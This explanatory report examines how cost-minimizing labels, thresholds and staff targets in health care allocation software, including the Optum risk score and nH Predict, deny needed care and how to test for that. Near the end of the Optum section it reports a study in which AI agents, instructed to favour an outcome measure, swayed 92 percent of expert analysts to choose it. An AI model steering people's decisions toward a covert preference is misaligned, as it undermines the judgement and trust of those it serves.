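# Cost-minimizing objectives in care allocation AI: how they cause hidden harm and how to test for it before use

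## How predictions decide who gets care, and where cost comes in

Care allocation systems are software that insurers, hospitals and public programmes use to help decide which patients receive a limited or expensive health service. Each system uses a predictive model to estimate something about a patient from records such as diagnoses, past bills and prescriptions. The model might estimate the patient's spending next year, the number of days they will spend in a nursing facility, or the probability that a requested treatment meets the coverage rules. A person or another piece of software then acts on that estimate.

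Most such systems are meant partly to save money, which is often a legitimate aim. Harm can follow when some part of the system uses cost in place of medical need. The model may then predict its target very accurately while patients who need care go without it. Ordinary accuracy tests do not catch this because they compare predictions with recorded data, which seldom include medical need.

### Three allocation decisions

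Imagine a 58-year-old woman with diabetes, kidney disease and high blood pressure. Her health plan runs a care management programme that gives extra nursing, appointments and coordination to patients it expects to have complex needs. The programme has room for a few percent of members, so the plan scores everybody and offers places to those with the highest scores. She never applied, so if her score is too low, she receives no letter and has nothing to appeal.

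An 81-year-old man who breaks his hip might have surgery and then move to a skilled nursing facility to learn to walk again. This is post-acute care, meaning care after a hospital stay, whether in a nursing facility, in a rehabilitation hospital or at home. His insurer has to decide how long it will pay, and may start from a prediction of his length of stay, which a tool called nH Predict supplies. The Medicare Payment Advisory Commission (MedPAC), which advises Congress, reports in its chapter *Post-acute care* (2026) that the average nursing-facility stay under the US government's own insurance lasted 30.7 days in 2024. MedPAC also found no clear criteria for which patients need what level of post-acute care, so there is no agreed right answer to check this man's prediction against.

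The last patient is a 67-year-old woman whose doctor requests 14 sessions of physical therapy after a shoulder operation. Her insurer requires prior authorization, meaning that it must approve the care before it will pay. It approves ten sessions, an outcome that the health research organisation KFF counts as a partial denial. Private Medicare insurers decided nearly 53 million requests in 2024 and denied 7.7 percent of them in whole or in part (KFF, *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024*, 2026).

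Refusal rates vary widely by insurer. *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (KFF, 2026) found that insurers refused at least one in eight standard prior authorization requests in 2025 across private Medicare plans, private Medicaid plans and the federal insurance marketplaces. Insurers' rates ranged from 2 to 25 percent, according to *Prior authorization denials vary widely among insurers, first-of-its-kind data shows* (Hughes, 2026). The number of reviews may be falling. *Prior authorizations fell after insurer pledges* (Axios, 2026) reports that insurers' trade groups claim 6.5 million fewer reviews after a round of voluntary pledges, but the figure comes from a survey of the groups' own members.

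### Who pays and who gains

Medicare covers Americans over 65 and some disabled people, and it comes in two forms with opposite incentives. In traditional Medicare, the government pays doctors, hospitals and nursing facilities directly for the care they provide. It pays nursing facilities a set rate for each day of care, for up to 100 days, and the patient owes nothing until a daily copayment begins on day 21, as MedPAC's *Skilled Nursing Facility Services Payment System* (2025) explains. The facility therefore receives more money the longer a patient stays within that limit, and the patient has no financial reason to leave before the copayment begins. Facilities' margins on these patients have exceeded 10 percent for more than two decades.

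In Medicare Advantage, the government pays a private plan a fixed amount per member, and the plan pays for the care. That amount averages $16,242 a year in 2026, according to MedPAC's *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026). The plan keeps whatever it does not spend on care, at least at first. Traditional Medicare's average payment of $20,970 for a 30.7-day stay comes to about $683 a day. A plan paying similar rates keeps roughly $4,800 if the man with the broken hip leaves a week earlier. Plans negotiate their own prices, so the amount varies, but a shorter stay still saves the plan money.

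Fixed payment can also reward good care. A plan that keeps a diabetic member out of hospital saves the cost of the admission, so unlike a hospital paid per admission, it has a financial reason to spend on prevention. The plan gains by spending less in total, which it can do either by preventing illness or by withholding treatment.

Patterns of use fit these incentives. Medicare Advantage members had 43 nursing-facility stays per 1,000 people in 2023, compared with 53 in traditional Medicare, according to *MedPAC Data Shows Lower SNF Use Among Medicare Advantage Beneficiaries*, from AHCA/NCAL, the nursing homes' trade association. In preliminary estimates, MedPAC (2026) found that members' hospital stays were 11.2 percent longer than those of comparable patients, and 19.6 percent longer for those going on to a nursing facility. Neither comparison shows whether anyone missed care they needed.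 People who join Medicare Advantage also tend to cost less than their recorded health predicts, even before the plan manages their care, so some of the gap in nursing-facility use may come from who joins.

On balance, the savings do not reach taxpayers. MedPAC estimates that the government will spend 14 percent more on Medicare Advantage members in 2026 than it would if they were in traditional Medicare, a difference of $76 billion. Members receive part of that money as extra benefits, such as dental care or lower copayments, which many of them value. Medicare Advantage had 34.9 million members in 2025, 55 percent of those eligible, so most of Medicare now operates under private plans' incentives.

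### Target, label and proxy

We need three terms to say exactly where a prediction goes wrong. The *target* is what the system's owners want it to achieve or measure, such as medical need or benefit from care. The *label* is the recorded quantity the model learns to predict, such as next year's spending. A *proxy* is any measurable quantity that stands in for the target. Labels in health care are usually proxies, because hospitals and insurers record bills and decisions much more completely than they record need.

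A model trained on patient records X learns to estimate the average label Y for patients with those records. Its developers then test it by comparing its estimates with Y in patients it has not seen. Neither step uses the target T. If Y and T diverge for some group of patients, the model will reproduce the gap and score well for doing so.

| Decision | Target | A label the records offer | How the label can depart from the target |
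|---|---|---|---|
| Care management | Benefit from extra nursing and coordination | Next year's spending | Patients who struggle to reach a doctor cost less at the same level of illness |
| Length of post-acute care | Days until the patient can safely leave | Days that earlier patients stayed | Earlier stays reflect payment rules as well as recovery |
| Prior authorization | Whether the request meets the coverage rules | Earlier reviewers' decisions | Earlier reviewers' mistakes enter the data as correct answers |

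### Where a cost objective can sit

Cost can enter through **the label**. A plan that ranks members by predicted spending, as the Optum risk score did, uses cost to measure need, however it describes the program. The woman with diabetes loses her place if she has been ill but her care has cost little.

Cost can also enter through **the decision rule**, the step that turns a score into an action. One insurer described such a rule in the *Health Insurance Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Results* from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), the body of state insurance regulators. Its vendor, Cohere, compares a new request with past requests that clinicians reviewed, estimates the probability that the care is medically necessary, and approves the request if that probability is above a preset threshold. The label is a clinical judgement in which spending plays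 no part, but cost can still influence where someone sets the threshold.

A simplified case shows how much that choice matters. Let p be the probability that a request meets the coverage rules, a the loss from paying for care that does not meet them, and d the loss from refusing care that does. Approving has an expected loss of (1 − p) × a, and refusing has an expected loss of p × d, so approving is better when p exceeds a / (a + d). To use invented figures, suppose the treatment costs $3,000. An insurer that values the patient's lost health at $27,000 should approve anything above 3,000 / 30,000, or 10 percent. An insurer that counts only the $500 it would spend on handling a complaint should approve nothing below 3,000 / 3,500, or about 86 percent. The first insurer would approve a request with a 60 percent chance of meeting the rules and the second would refuse it, even if both used the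 same model, with the same label and the same accuracy.

Several insurers told NAIC that they let software approve requests but leave every refusal to a person. A high approval threshold therefore sends more patients' requests to human reviewers. Cost can influence those reviews through **the financial or staff target around the model**. A reviewer may have a quota, or a case manager may have to keep nursing-facility stays close to the predicted length. A vendor's fee may also depend on savings. In WISeR, a trial of prior authorization in traditional Medicare, technology companies earn a share of the spending they avert. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, sets out the terms in its *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications (RFA)* (2025).

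An auditor can find the label in the training data and the threshold in the software's settings, but will find a savings target only in contracts, bonus plans and performance reviews. An insurer can truthfully state that its model uses no cost data and still run the process to cut spending. Conversely, a model that predicts spending does no harm to patients if the finance department uses it to set next year's budget.

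### The case for controlling cost

People who defend cost control point out that much health spending does not improve health. CMS estimates that 25 percent of US health spending is waste, which it defines as spending that the country could cut without worsening care or outcomes. People pay for that waste through taxes, premiums or lower wages. Medicare cost $1.1 trillion in 2024, or 3.8 percent of national output, and is projected to exceed 5 percent by 2032, according to a summary by the Kansas Hospital Association. Limited budgets also affect individual patients, since a nurse who spends time calling a member with little to gain has less time to call the woman with diabetes.

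Unneeded care can also injure patients, since any operation carries some risk even when the patient has nothing to gain from it. CMS cites a 2019 study which estimated that treatment by providers whom the government later prosecuted for fraud or abuse contributed to as many as 6,700 premature deaths in traditional Medicare. Paying for each service also seems to lead providers to give care that patients don't need. Medicare used to pay nursing facilities more when they gave more therapy. When it stopped in the 2020 payment year, facilities cut therapy minutes, and MedPAC's quality measures stayed level or improved slightly.

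Review before payment has also worked reasonably well, at least for services prone to abuse. In 2014, Medicare began to require prior authorization in some states for repeated, scheduled, non-emergency ambulance trips. The programme saved about $650 million over four years, according to KFF, and CMS reports that its evaluators found no rise in emergency visits, hospital admissions or deaths. This is good evidence for a narrow service, but it applies less easily to an 81-year-old's rehabilitation, where clinicians may disagree about what he needs.

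The 25 percent figure also needs careful reading. One of the two papers CMS cites for it, by William Shrank and colleagues, put annual waste at $760 billion to $935 billion. The largest items were administrative complexity, at $265.6 billion, and excessive prices, at $230.7 billion to $240.5 billion, according to The Fiscal Times. Refusing care reduces neither, and prior authorization adds paperwork. Overtreatment and low-value care accounted for $75.7 billion to $101.2 billion, according to Medical Xpress' *Cost of waste in U.S. health system estimated* (2019). That is about a tenth of the waste, or 2 to 3 percent of health spending, and it excludes fraud, which reviewers can also catch.

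Shrank was chief medical officer of Humana, one of the two largest Medicare Advantage insurers, though administrative complexity, which tops the list of waste, reflects poorly on insurers. Shrank and his coauthors also estimated that known remedies would remove only a quarter of the waste, or about 5 percent of health spending (The Salt Lake Tribune, 2019). Savings on that scale give a payer good reason to look for unneeded care, but they don't justify assuming that a quarter of the requests it receives are waste.

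### How widely insurers use these tools

The fullest count of insurers using AI comes from the NAIC survey, which 16 states sent to large health insurers in October 2024, with answers due the following January. Of 93 companies, 84 percent used AI or machine learning somewhere in their business. The survey's other headline figures combine companies that use a tool with those that plan to use it or are exploring it. Among the 76 companies that sell individual health plans, considerably fewer had a system in production than those figures suggest.

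| Purpose | Use, plan or explore | In production |
|---|---|---|
| Utilization management (checking and steering the use of services) | 71% | 40 of 76 |
| Approving prior authorization requests | 68% | 29 of 76 |
| Disease management programmes | 61% | 29 of 76 |
| Refusing prior authorization requests | 12% | 4 of 76 |

Even "utilization management" covers several different uses. Of the 54 companies in that row, 42 named preventing hospital readmissions as a purpose, and only 14 named concurrent review, the checking of care while it is under way. The prior authorization count is also uncertain. In response to a separate question covering all the surveyed lines of business, only 18 companies reported having AI in production for prior authorization. NAIC's *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis* (2025) reports this as 29 percent, apparently leaving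 out companies with no plans in the area. Of the 76 companies, 28 had AI from a utilization management vendor in production, so part of any cost objective may be in a contract between two firms.

The survey did not cover Medicare Advantage, and its answers are now almost two years old, but it remains a standard reference. The Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026) relied on it in March 2026. Newer reports suggest wider use but don't measure it as closely. PYMNTS's *Insurers Move AI Upstream Into the Care Decision* (2026) reports that insurers now use AI in deciding which patients to flag, which treatments to approve in advance and what care to recommend. Insurance Business' *Most health plans use AI but few have policies to govern it* reports on a more recent industry survey, in which more than 90 percent of insurers and providers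 expected to spend more on AI and cybersecurity over the next year, and 72 percent of insurers thought a person should always review clinical recommendations.

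## The Optum risk score: predicted cost used as a measure of need

Vendors rarely let outsiders examine the scores that select patients for care management, so researchers usually have to guess why a model favours one group over another. For *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, published in *Science*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) were able to obtain a widely used score, the records that went into it, the quantity it predicted and the later health of the patients it ranked. At the same score, Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients, and the researchers traced the gap to the choice of label. The study is the best-known example of *label choice bias*, an error in patient selection that comes from predicting the wrong quantity, however accurately.

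The paper does not name the product or its maker. The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal identified the seller as Optum, the health services arm of UnitedHealth Group, in coverage that KFF Health News collected in October 2019. UnitedHealth Group also owns the largest US health insurer. Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019) identified the product as Impact Pro. According to an earlier conference abstract from the research team, *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm that Guides Health Decisions* (2019), it reached more than 70 million people. By industry estimates, all tools of this kind together reached about 200 million people a year in the United States.

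### How the hospital used the score

The data covered patients who received primary care at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015 and whose insurance contracts made the hospital bear part of the financial risk of their care. The main sample had 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White. All of them had insurance, 71.2 percent through commercial plans and the rest through Medicare, so lack of coverage cannot explain the differences between the two groups.

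The software used each patient's insurance claims from one year to predict their total medical spending in the next. The claims data included age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, procedures, medications and detailed costs, but the software left out race. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of the risk score for its care management programme. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their primary care doctors, who received further information about each patient and considered whether to enrol them.

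Ideally, the hospital would have chosen the patients who would benefit most from the programme, but it is hard to estimate how each patient would fare with and without it. Health systems usually assume instead that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most, and the developers of this score used cost to represent need. Obermeyer and colleagues tested only whether cost represents need well. They did not measure how much health anyone lost by not getting a place in the programme.

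### Equal costs, unequal illness

The usual check for this kind of bias is calibration, the agreement between a score and the average outcome of people who receive that score. A score R is calibrated across race for an outcome Y if Black and White patients with the same R have the same average Y:

E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, White]

An audit's result depends on which outcome the auditor compares with the score. The score did well when the outcome was cost, because Black and White patients with similar scores had similar costs. At the median score, costs in the following year were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. In the top 5 percent of scores, they were $35,541 and $34,059. An auditor who compared predicted costs with actual costs, separately for each race, would have approved the model.

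The same score did badly at predicting health. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8, a gap of 26.3 percent. A count of conditions depends partly on who gets a diagnosis, so the researchers also compared laboratory results and blood pressure readings. At the same score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia, and higher cholesterol. Their systolic blood pressure was 5.7 mmHg higher, and their HbA1c, a measure of blood sugar over recent months, was 0.6 percentage points higher. The paper estimates from other trials and long-term studies that these two gaps correspond to differences in mortality of 7.6 and 30 percent, respectively. The researchers did not count deaths among the hospital's patients.

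Black and White patients could have the same costs but different health because the hospital's Black patients generated less spending when they were equally ill. Care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than care for White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. The gap was still $1,144 after accounting for which conditions each patient had. A model that predicts spending accurately has to reproduce this difference, so it gives a Black patient a lower score than an equally sick White patient.

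Comparing averages would not have revealed the problem. Black patients had more active conditions than White patients (an average of 1.9 compared with 1.2), so their care cost more ($8,442 a year compared with $7,540). Their average risk score was also slightly higher.

Black patients also had lower costs than White patients for inpatient surgery and outpatient specialists, but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis, which suggests that they received less care before their illnesses became severe. The paper discusses possible reasons, including difficulties with transport, work and child care, doctors' attitudes, and patients' trust. In one trial that randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or a White doctor, those with a Black doctor accepted more of the recommended preventive care. The hospital's data do not show how much each cause contributed.

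### The swap simulation

The researchers ran a simulation to measure how the gap affected programme places. They compared the White patient just above the cut-off with the Black patient just below it, and gave the place to the Black patient if the White patient had fewer chronic conditions. They repeated the swap until the two patients at the margin were equally healthy by this measure. With the cut-off at the 97th percentile, this raised the Black share of automatically identified patients from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

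The 46.5 percent figure, the study's most quoted result, is not a forecast of what a better model would achieve, because the simulation relied on the conditions that patients turned out to have, which no model knows in advance. The simulation also brought in only Black patients, although some White patients below the cut-off were surely also sick. The experiment with new labels gives a more realistic idea of what a hospital could change.

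### Three labels for the same records

The researchers trained three new models on the hospital's data, using the same method and again leaving out race. The models differed only in the label they predicted: total cost, avoidable cost (which the researchers defined as spending on emergency visits and hospital admissions), or the number of chronic conditions that would flare up during the year. The researchers trained the models on two thirds of the sample and reported results for the other third.

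The table shows the share of each outcome accounted for by patients at or above the 97th percentile of each model's predictions, and the share of those patients who were Black.

| Label | All spending | Avoidable spending | Active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
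| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model did best on the outcome it was trained to predict. Obermeyer and colleagues call the three models' performance notably similar, which is fair for avoidable spending but slightly overstated for the other outcomes. The conditions model's top group had about 40 percent more chronic illness than the total cost model's. Still, a developer could have defended any of the three labels as a sign of who would benefit, and the choice of label could nearly double the Black share of the top group.

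The avoidable spending column should interest a finance department most. Changing the prediction target from total cost to chronic conditions lowered the top group's share of avoidable spending only from 18.7 to 18.2 percent. The top group selected by the conditions model accounted for much less of total spending, but care management nurses cannot reduce a large part of that spending.

### How much doctors corrected

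The hospital did not enrol patients on the score alone, so doctors could correct it. Enrolled patients made up 1.3 percent of the sample, and 19.2 percent of them were Black. To see how much human judgement affected that share, the researchers simulated other ways of filling the same number of places.

| How the places are filled | Black share of enrolled patients | Share of all active chronic conditions |
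|---|---|---|
| Actual enrolment | 19.2% | 3.3% |
| At random within each score band | 18.3% | 3.4% |
| Worst predicted health within each score band | 26.9% | 6.4% |
| Highest predicted cost | 17.2% | 4.7% |
| Worst predicted health overall | 29.2% | 7.6% |

According to the paper, doctors corrected a small part of the bias, but even that may overstate their effect. The difference between 19.2 and 18.3 percent has a P value of 0.83, so chance could easily explain it. The patients who enrolled also had no more chronic illness than a random draw from the same score bands, and less than half as much as the patients with the worst predicted health.

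Doctors were not responsible for all of this. Eligibility also depended on a patient's practice, on continuous insurance and on living outside a nursing home, and the simulations could not reproduce every rule. Some doctors may also have chosen patients who seemed likely to take part. But these results give hospitals little reason to rely on doctors to make up for a poor label.

### The maker's replication and the public response

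The researchers took no money from the manufacturer and had no contact with it until they had finished their analysis. When they shared the results, the manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own national data on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients and found the same problem. After accounting for risk score, Black patients in that dataset had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients.

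The researchers and the company then tried a new label, an index that combined predicted health with predicted cost. They kept the sample, the predictors and the training process. The excess fell to 7,758 conditions, a reduction of 84 percent. Because only the label changed, this is strong evidence that the label caused most of the gap. A buyer who cares about spending can therefore keep cost as part of the model. The paper describes the new label as a first step, with improvements planned for a later version of the product, so the 84 percent reduction was measured during development, not in what hospitals later used.

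UnitedHealth Group defended the product, correctly telling the Star Tribune that the researchers had confirmed that its cost model was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do". The company added that Impact Pro also used more than 600 clinical measures to identify gaps in patients' care, which doctors and health systems could address. Hospitals therefore had information beyond the score, but the hospital in the study still applied its cut-offs to the score.

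On 25 October 2019, New York's financial services and health departments wrote to UnitedHealth Group's chief executive, calling on the company to show that the algorithm was not racially discriminatory or stop using it. Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias* reported that the state had opened an investigation and that the letter described the results as unlawful in New York, whether or not anyone had intended them. Eight of the top US health insurers declined to comment for Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, as did the Society of Actuaries, whose members build and assess such models.

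### Should a programme meant to save money predict cost?

Cost is a defensible label. Care management exists partly to reduce spending, and patients with the highest future costs may offer the largest savings. Cost also combines many kinds of care in one number that insurers already record. The Society of Actuaries had compared ten widely used models, including this one, by how accurately they predicted cost, so the manufacturer was following normal practice. Obermeyer and colleagues themselves call its choice reasonable.

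Predicting cost is easiest to defend when the buyer wants to know about cost. *Ethical Machine Learning in Health Care* (2020) distinguishes developers who use cost to represent future need from those who want to find expensive patients in order to reduce total spending. For the second group, cost is the right label because it is what they want to predict.

Obermeyer and colleagues reply that total cost is a poor guide even to savings. Care management saves money mainly by preventing the sudden deterioration that sends people to hospital, and it tends to increase spending on primary care and help at home. A patient who takes a very expensive drug for a stable condition may have a high predicted cost that better coordination will not reduce. A payer interested only in saving money should therefore predict avoidable cost rather than total cost.

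The retraining results support this. The avoidable cost model's top group accounted for 21.5 percent of avoidable spending, compared with 18.7 percent for the total cost model's, and a larger share of its patients were Black. The total cost label was therefore worse at identifying patients with avoidable spending, which is the purpose its defenders give for using it. However, the experiment did not measure savings, and it counted all emergency and hospital spending as avoidable, although some of it could not have been prevented.

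Saving money and improving health still conflict to some extent. The conditions model selected patients with more chronic illness but less avoidable spending than the avoidable cost model did. Even with better statistics, a payer would have to decide how much of one goal to give up for the other.

### Later tests and a contrary result

The most important contrary evidence comes from Milliman, an actuarial firm that sells competing risk scores. In *Testing Milliman Advanced Risk Adjuster models for racial bias*, Rode and Leida (2020) examined two models that also predict cost. They used traditional Medicare records for 135,247 Black people and an equal number of White people with a similar spread of ages. Among people in the top 3 percent of scores from one model, Black people averaged 21.5 chronic conditions and White people 21.7. When they redrew the sample 10,000 times, the gap never exceeded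 5 percent. The other model gave similar results.

If that finding is right, a cost label doesn't always produce a large racial gap in health. Rode and Leida suggest that their models did better because they leave out past costs and make little use of procedure codes, both of which reflect how much treatment a patient could get. The models also use the setting of each diagnosis, since a diagnosis in an emergency department may indicate more risk than one at a routine visit.

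The test has weaknesses. Milliman was assessing its own product, and it counted conditions from insurance claims, without the laboratory results available in the hospital study. People who rarely see a doctor will have fewer recorded conditions as well as lower costs, so the test could miss the patients at issue. Milliman acknowledges that the test does not capture unrecorded conditions. In the age-matched sample, Black and White members had almost the same number of conditions, 9.4 and 9.3, whereas Black patients at the hospital had over 50 percent more than White patients. The populations may differ, but some illness may also be missing from the claims. Milliman also excluded people with end-stage kidney disease, although Black patients at the hospital had higher dialysis costs than White patients.

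Milliman's explanation has some independent support. In *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) trained two models to predict cost, using synthetic records that the 2019 team had released and that follow the statistical patterns of the real ones. One model used all 150 available predictors, including past spending and demographics, while the other used only the 128 that described current health. The researchers then counted how many of the patients each model selected had at least three chronic conditions in the following year. The smaller model selected more of these patients at every programme size, and it also selected more Black patients.

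Including past spending improved the prediction of cost, which is the model's label, but it can make the model worse at finding need. Suppose two patients have the same diagnoses, but one spent twice as much last year, perhaps because she lives near good specialists. She will probably spend more next year as well, without being any sicker.

The paper also proves a general condition for when to leave out a predictor. Let Y be the label, T the target, X the other records and Z the predictor. Suppose the prediction is linear in Z and that, among patients with the same X, Z is on average positively correlated with Y, while its correlation with T is zero or negative. Then leaving out Z reduces the expected squared error in predicting T. The same holds with the signs reversed. A developer can calculate Z's correlation with Y from the data, but usually has to make an assumption about its correlation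 with T.

This experiment does not recreate the Optum score, because the larger model included race and Optum's did not. Together with Milliman's test, the experiment suggests that the choice of inputs can limit the harm from training a model to predict cost.

Singh and Ramamurthy (2019) looked for the same problem in a nationally representative US survey. *Understanding racial bias in health using the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey data* reports that simple statistical corrections could narrow the health gap between Black and White people in the top tenth of predictions. A developer who has no better label could use such corrections, although the team that studied the Optum score in 2019 argued that a better label makes them unnecessary.

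*Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error* (2023) found that, in the released data, how well cost stood in for chronic illness depended on whether a patient was already enrolled in the programme. Enrolment can change both a patient's health and the care they use, so a model trained on past costs may partly reflect earlier decisions about who got help. This problem seems separate from the racial gap, because the 2019 team checked whether the programme affected Black and White patients differently and found no sign that it did.

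### Are cost labels still in use?

In February 2024, Obermeyer, the study's lead author, told the US Senate Finance Committee that many of the biased algorithms "remain in use today", but gave no count of the products involved. The written testimony, *AI will transform medicine and the health care system* (2024), adds that many models that predict cost are still sold as predicting "health risks" or "health needs". It also argues that the problem extends to poorer, rural and less-educated patients, and to anyone else who receives less care than they need. The testimony discloses that Obermeyer co-founded a company that evaluates medical algorithms. Obermeyer also testified that it was unclear whether anyone still marketed the Optum score itself, according to KFF Health News' *Senators Weigh Whether Health Care AI Needs a Leash*.

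Some researchers also still test cost models for bias by comparing predicted with observed costs for each racial and ethnic group, which is the test the Optum score passed. In 2024, *Prediction of non emergent acute care utilization and cost* described using this test on a model for patients on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes. The researchers also predicted emergency visits and hospital admissions and compared error rates across groups, so cost was not their only measure.

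There is less evidence for 2025 and 2026. Researchers know about the problem and often use the 2019 data as a test case. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025), for example, used 1,024 patient records to compare the three original labels and identify the least biased. But researchers' interest is little evidence of what vendors sell. Hospitals and insurers will keep buying cost models to set budgets and prices, and they may be tempted to use the same scores to choose patients. Cost labels probably remain common in care management, but nobody appears to have published a count.

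Developers can now also ask an AI model to write the prediction code. In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, Zhang and Coston (2026) gave this task to 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic, using a modified version of the 2019 synthetic data with cost as the outcome. They tested whether the code would estimate what each patient would cost without the care management programme, which may have changed the costs of those who enrolled. Without guidance, the models available in August 2026 did this in none of 180 responses, and newer models did it in 3 of 150. When the prompt explained in plain language how the programme affected costs and how the hospital would use the predictions, the newer models succeeded 99 percent of the time.

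Fewer than 1 percent of the patients in those data had enrolled, so this mistake would probably change few scores. The study also fixed cost as the outcome measure and did not test whether the models would flag problems with this choice. But AI models may well influence which outcome measure people choose. Zhang and Coston cite an experiment by Anthropic in which 92 percent of expert analysts selected the outcome measure that their AI agent had been instructed, at random, to favour.

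## nH Predict: length-of-stay estimates and the end of coverage

nH Predict, another product of UnitedHealth Group's Optum division, estimates how many days of care a patient will use after leaving hospital. Its output is a number of days rather than a sum of money, so the dispute about it concerns what insurers do with the estimate. Patients' families say that UnitedHealth treats it as the date on which to stop paying. UnitedHealth says that the tool only helps people plan for discharge.

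Obermeyer and colleagues could test the Optum risk score on the records that went into it, but no outside researcher appears to have had similar access to nH Predict. Most public knowledge of the tool comes from former employees, internal documents that reporters and Senate investigators obtained, and lawsuits in which no court has yet decided the facts.

### A tool for shortening stays

Tom Scully, who ran Medicare under President George W. Bush, founded naviHealth, the company behind nH Predict. Scully bought a small analytics firm for $6 million because it had an algorithm for post-acute care. According to Ross and Herman (2023), in a series for the health news site STAT, naviHealth then offered to manage Medicare Advantage members' care for the first 60 to 90 days after a hospital stay and to share any savings with their plans. Scully had noticed that many members spent 20 days in a nursing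 home, the length of stay that traditional Medicare covers without a copayment.

Optum bought naviHealth in May 2020 in a deal valued at $2.5 billion. By 2023, naviHealth also worked for Humana and many regional insurers, and could affect the care of more than 15 million people, about half of all Medicare Advantage members. In 2022, Optum executives published a paper reporting that naviHealth saved more than 20 percent per episode of care. UnitedHealth has since renamed the business Home & Community Care.

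To get an estimate, a case manager enters the patient's main diagnosis, other illnesses, age and living situation, then answers questions about daily life, such as how much trouble the patient has eating with a spoon and how much help he needs to reach the toilet. The software compares these answers with a database of about six million earlier patients. Its report gives measures of mobility and cognition, the amount of therapy the patient will probably need, an expected length of stay and a target discharge date. For one man in his 80s with a broken shoulder, heart failure, kidney disease and diabetes, it estimated a stay of 17 days.

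naviHealth has not disclosed exactly where the records came from, which patients they describe, or how the patients break down by age, race, gender and income. A spokesperson told Ross and Herman that the database covers other Medicare Advantage members and includes their location and "social vulnerability". In 2023 the company could not point to any peer-reviewed study that compared predicted discharge dates with patients' outcomes, and it does not publish its internal tests. Outsiders therefore don't know how large the tool's errors are, or whether they are larger for some groups.

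The origin of the records matters because the length of a stay depends on more than recovery. Obermeyer told the reporters that it also depends on family support, how accessible the patient's home is and whether the patient can afford to remain. If an earlier patient left on day 14 because an insurer stopped paying, the database would record a 14-day stay, whether or not that patient could walk.

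### From the estimate to the end of payment

Suppose the 81-year-old man with the broken hip belongs to a plan that has hired naviHealth. The documents and interviews in Ross and Herman's series suggest that his case would go roughly as follows.

While a patient is still in hospital, a care coordinator runs nH Predict to assess his condition and the kind of care he may need next. After he moves to a nursing facility, the coordinator runs it again to estimate his length of stay, say 17 days. A training document told staff to mention the tentative discharge date on the first visit, so that a later refusal to pay would not surprise the patient, and to mention it again 24 to 48 hours before issuing the refusal.

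In between, the coordinator collects his medical records and times his progress reviews so that he can leave on the projected date. As the date approaches, the coordinator either asks for more days or recommends that payment stop, and one of naviHealth's physician reviewers decides. If the physician stops payment, the man can go home, appeal, or stay and pay the facility himself.

A physician therefore makes each refusal, as the company says, but the estimate sets the date by which someone has to argue for more care. A coordinator who thinks the man needs longer has to persuade others. Another training document suggested that when nurses said a patient could not safely leave, staff explain that the projection came from similar patients across the country and ask, "Why would this patient be any different?" A spokesperson said the document was meant to draw out evidence from nursing homes.

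Staff also doubted that physicians always checked the records. In 2021, naviHealth employees complained internally that reviewers had stopped payment for patients who still needed intravenous antibiotics, which Medicare counts as skilled care. A supervisor replied that one reviewer "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". A senior manager later told the reporters that the company was unaware of these complaints and that it trained its physicians to read every document in a case.

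The best-documented link between an estimate and a refusal dates from 2019, before Optum owned naviHealth, and involves a different insurer, Security Health Plan. Frances Walter, aged 85, had a shattered shoulder and an allergy to pain medicine. nH Predict estimated that she would need 16.6 days in a nursing home. Two days before the refusal, a naviHealth medical director cited that number when asserting that she no longer met Medicare's criteria. The insurer stopped paying on day 17, when notes showed that she could not dress or use the toilet without help. More than a year later, a federal judge called the decision "at best, speculative" and found that the insurer owed her for more than three weeks of care.

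In this case, a naviHealth physician used the estimate as a reason to end coverage. Reporters and lawyers mostly hear from patients who object, so the case cannot show how often this happens.

### The 1 percent target

According to internal documents that Ross and Herman obtained, naviHealth's 2022 goal required case managers to keep patients' total days in nursing facilities within 3 percent of nH Predict's projected total. For 2023, naviHealth cut the margin to less than 1 percent. If the tool projected a total of 100 days for ten patients, their combined stays had to be less than 101 days.

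The target applied to the total days across patients, so a case manager could obtain extra days for one patient if others left early. Patients who soon returned to hospital or chose to recover at home counted towards the total, which allowed some extra days for others, but the margin was still very small compared with the normal variation in recovery.

Suppose a case manager handles 300 stays a year. The estimates average 20 days and are correct on average, but the time patients actually need varies around them with a standard deviation of 10 days. If recoveries are independent, the total need will average 6,000 days, with a standard deviation of 10 × √300, or about 173 days. The 1 percent margin allows only 60 extra days, so a case manager who gave every patient exactly the days they needed would miss the target by chance in more than a third of years. To meet it in 19 years out of 20, she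 would have to plan for stays nearly 4 percent shorter than her patients needed.

Chance matters much less across a whole company. With hundreds of thousands of stays, a gap of more than 1 percent would probably mean that either the estimates or the facilities' practices had changed. naviHealth's spokesperson described the target in roughly this way, saying that it used company-wide data, was one of several measures and did not apply to any individual patient's care. If a case manager missed the target, supervisors would look into why.

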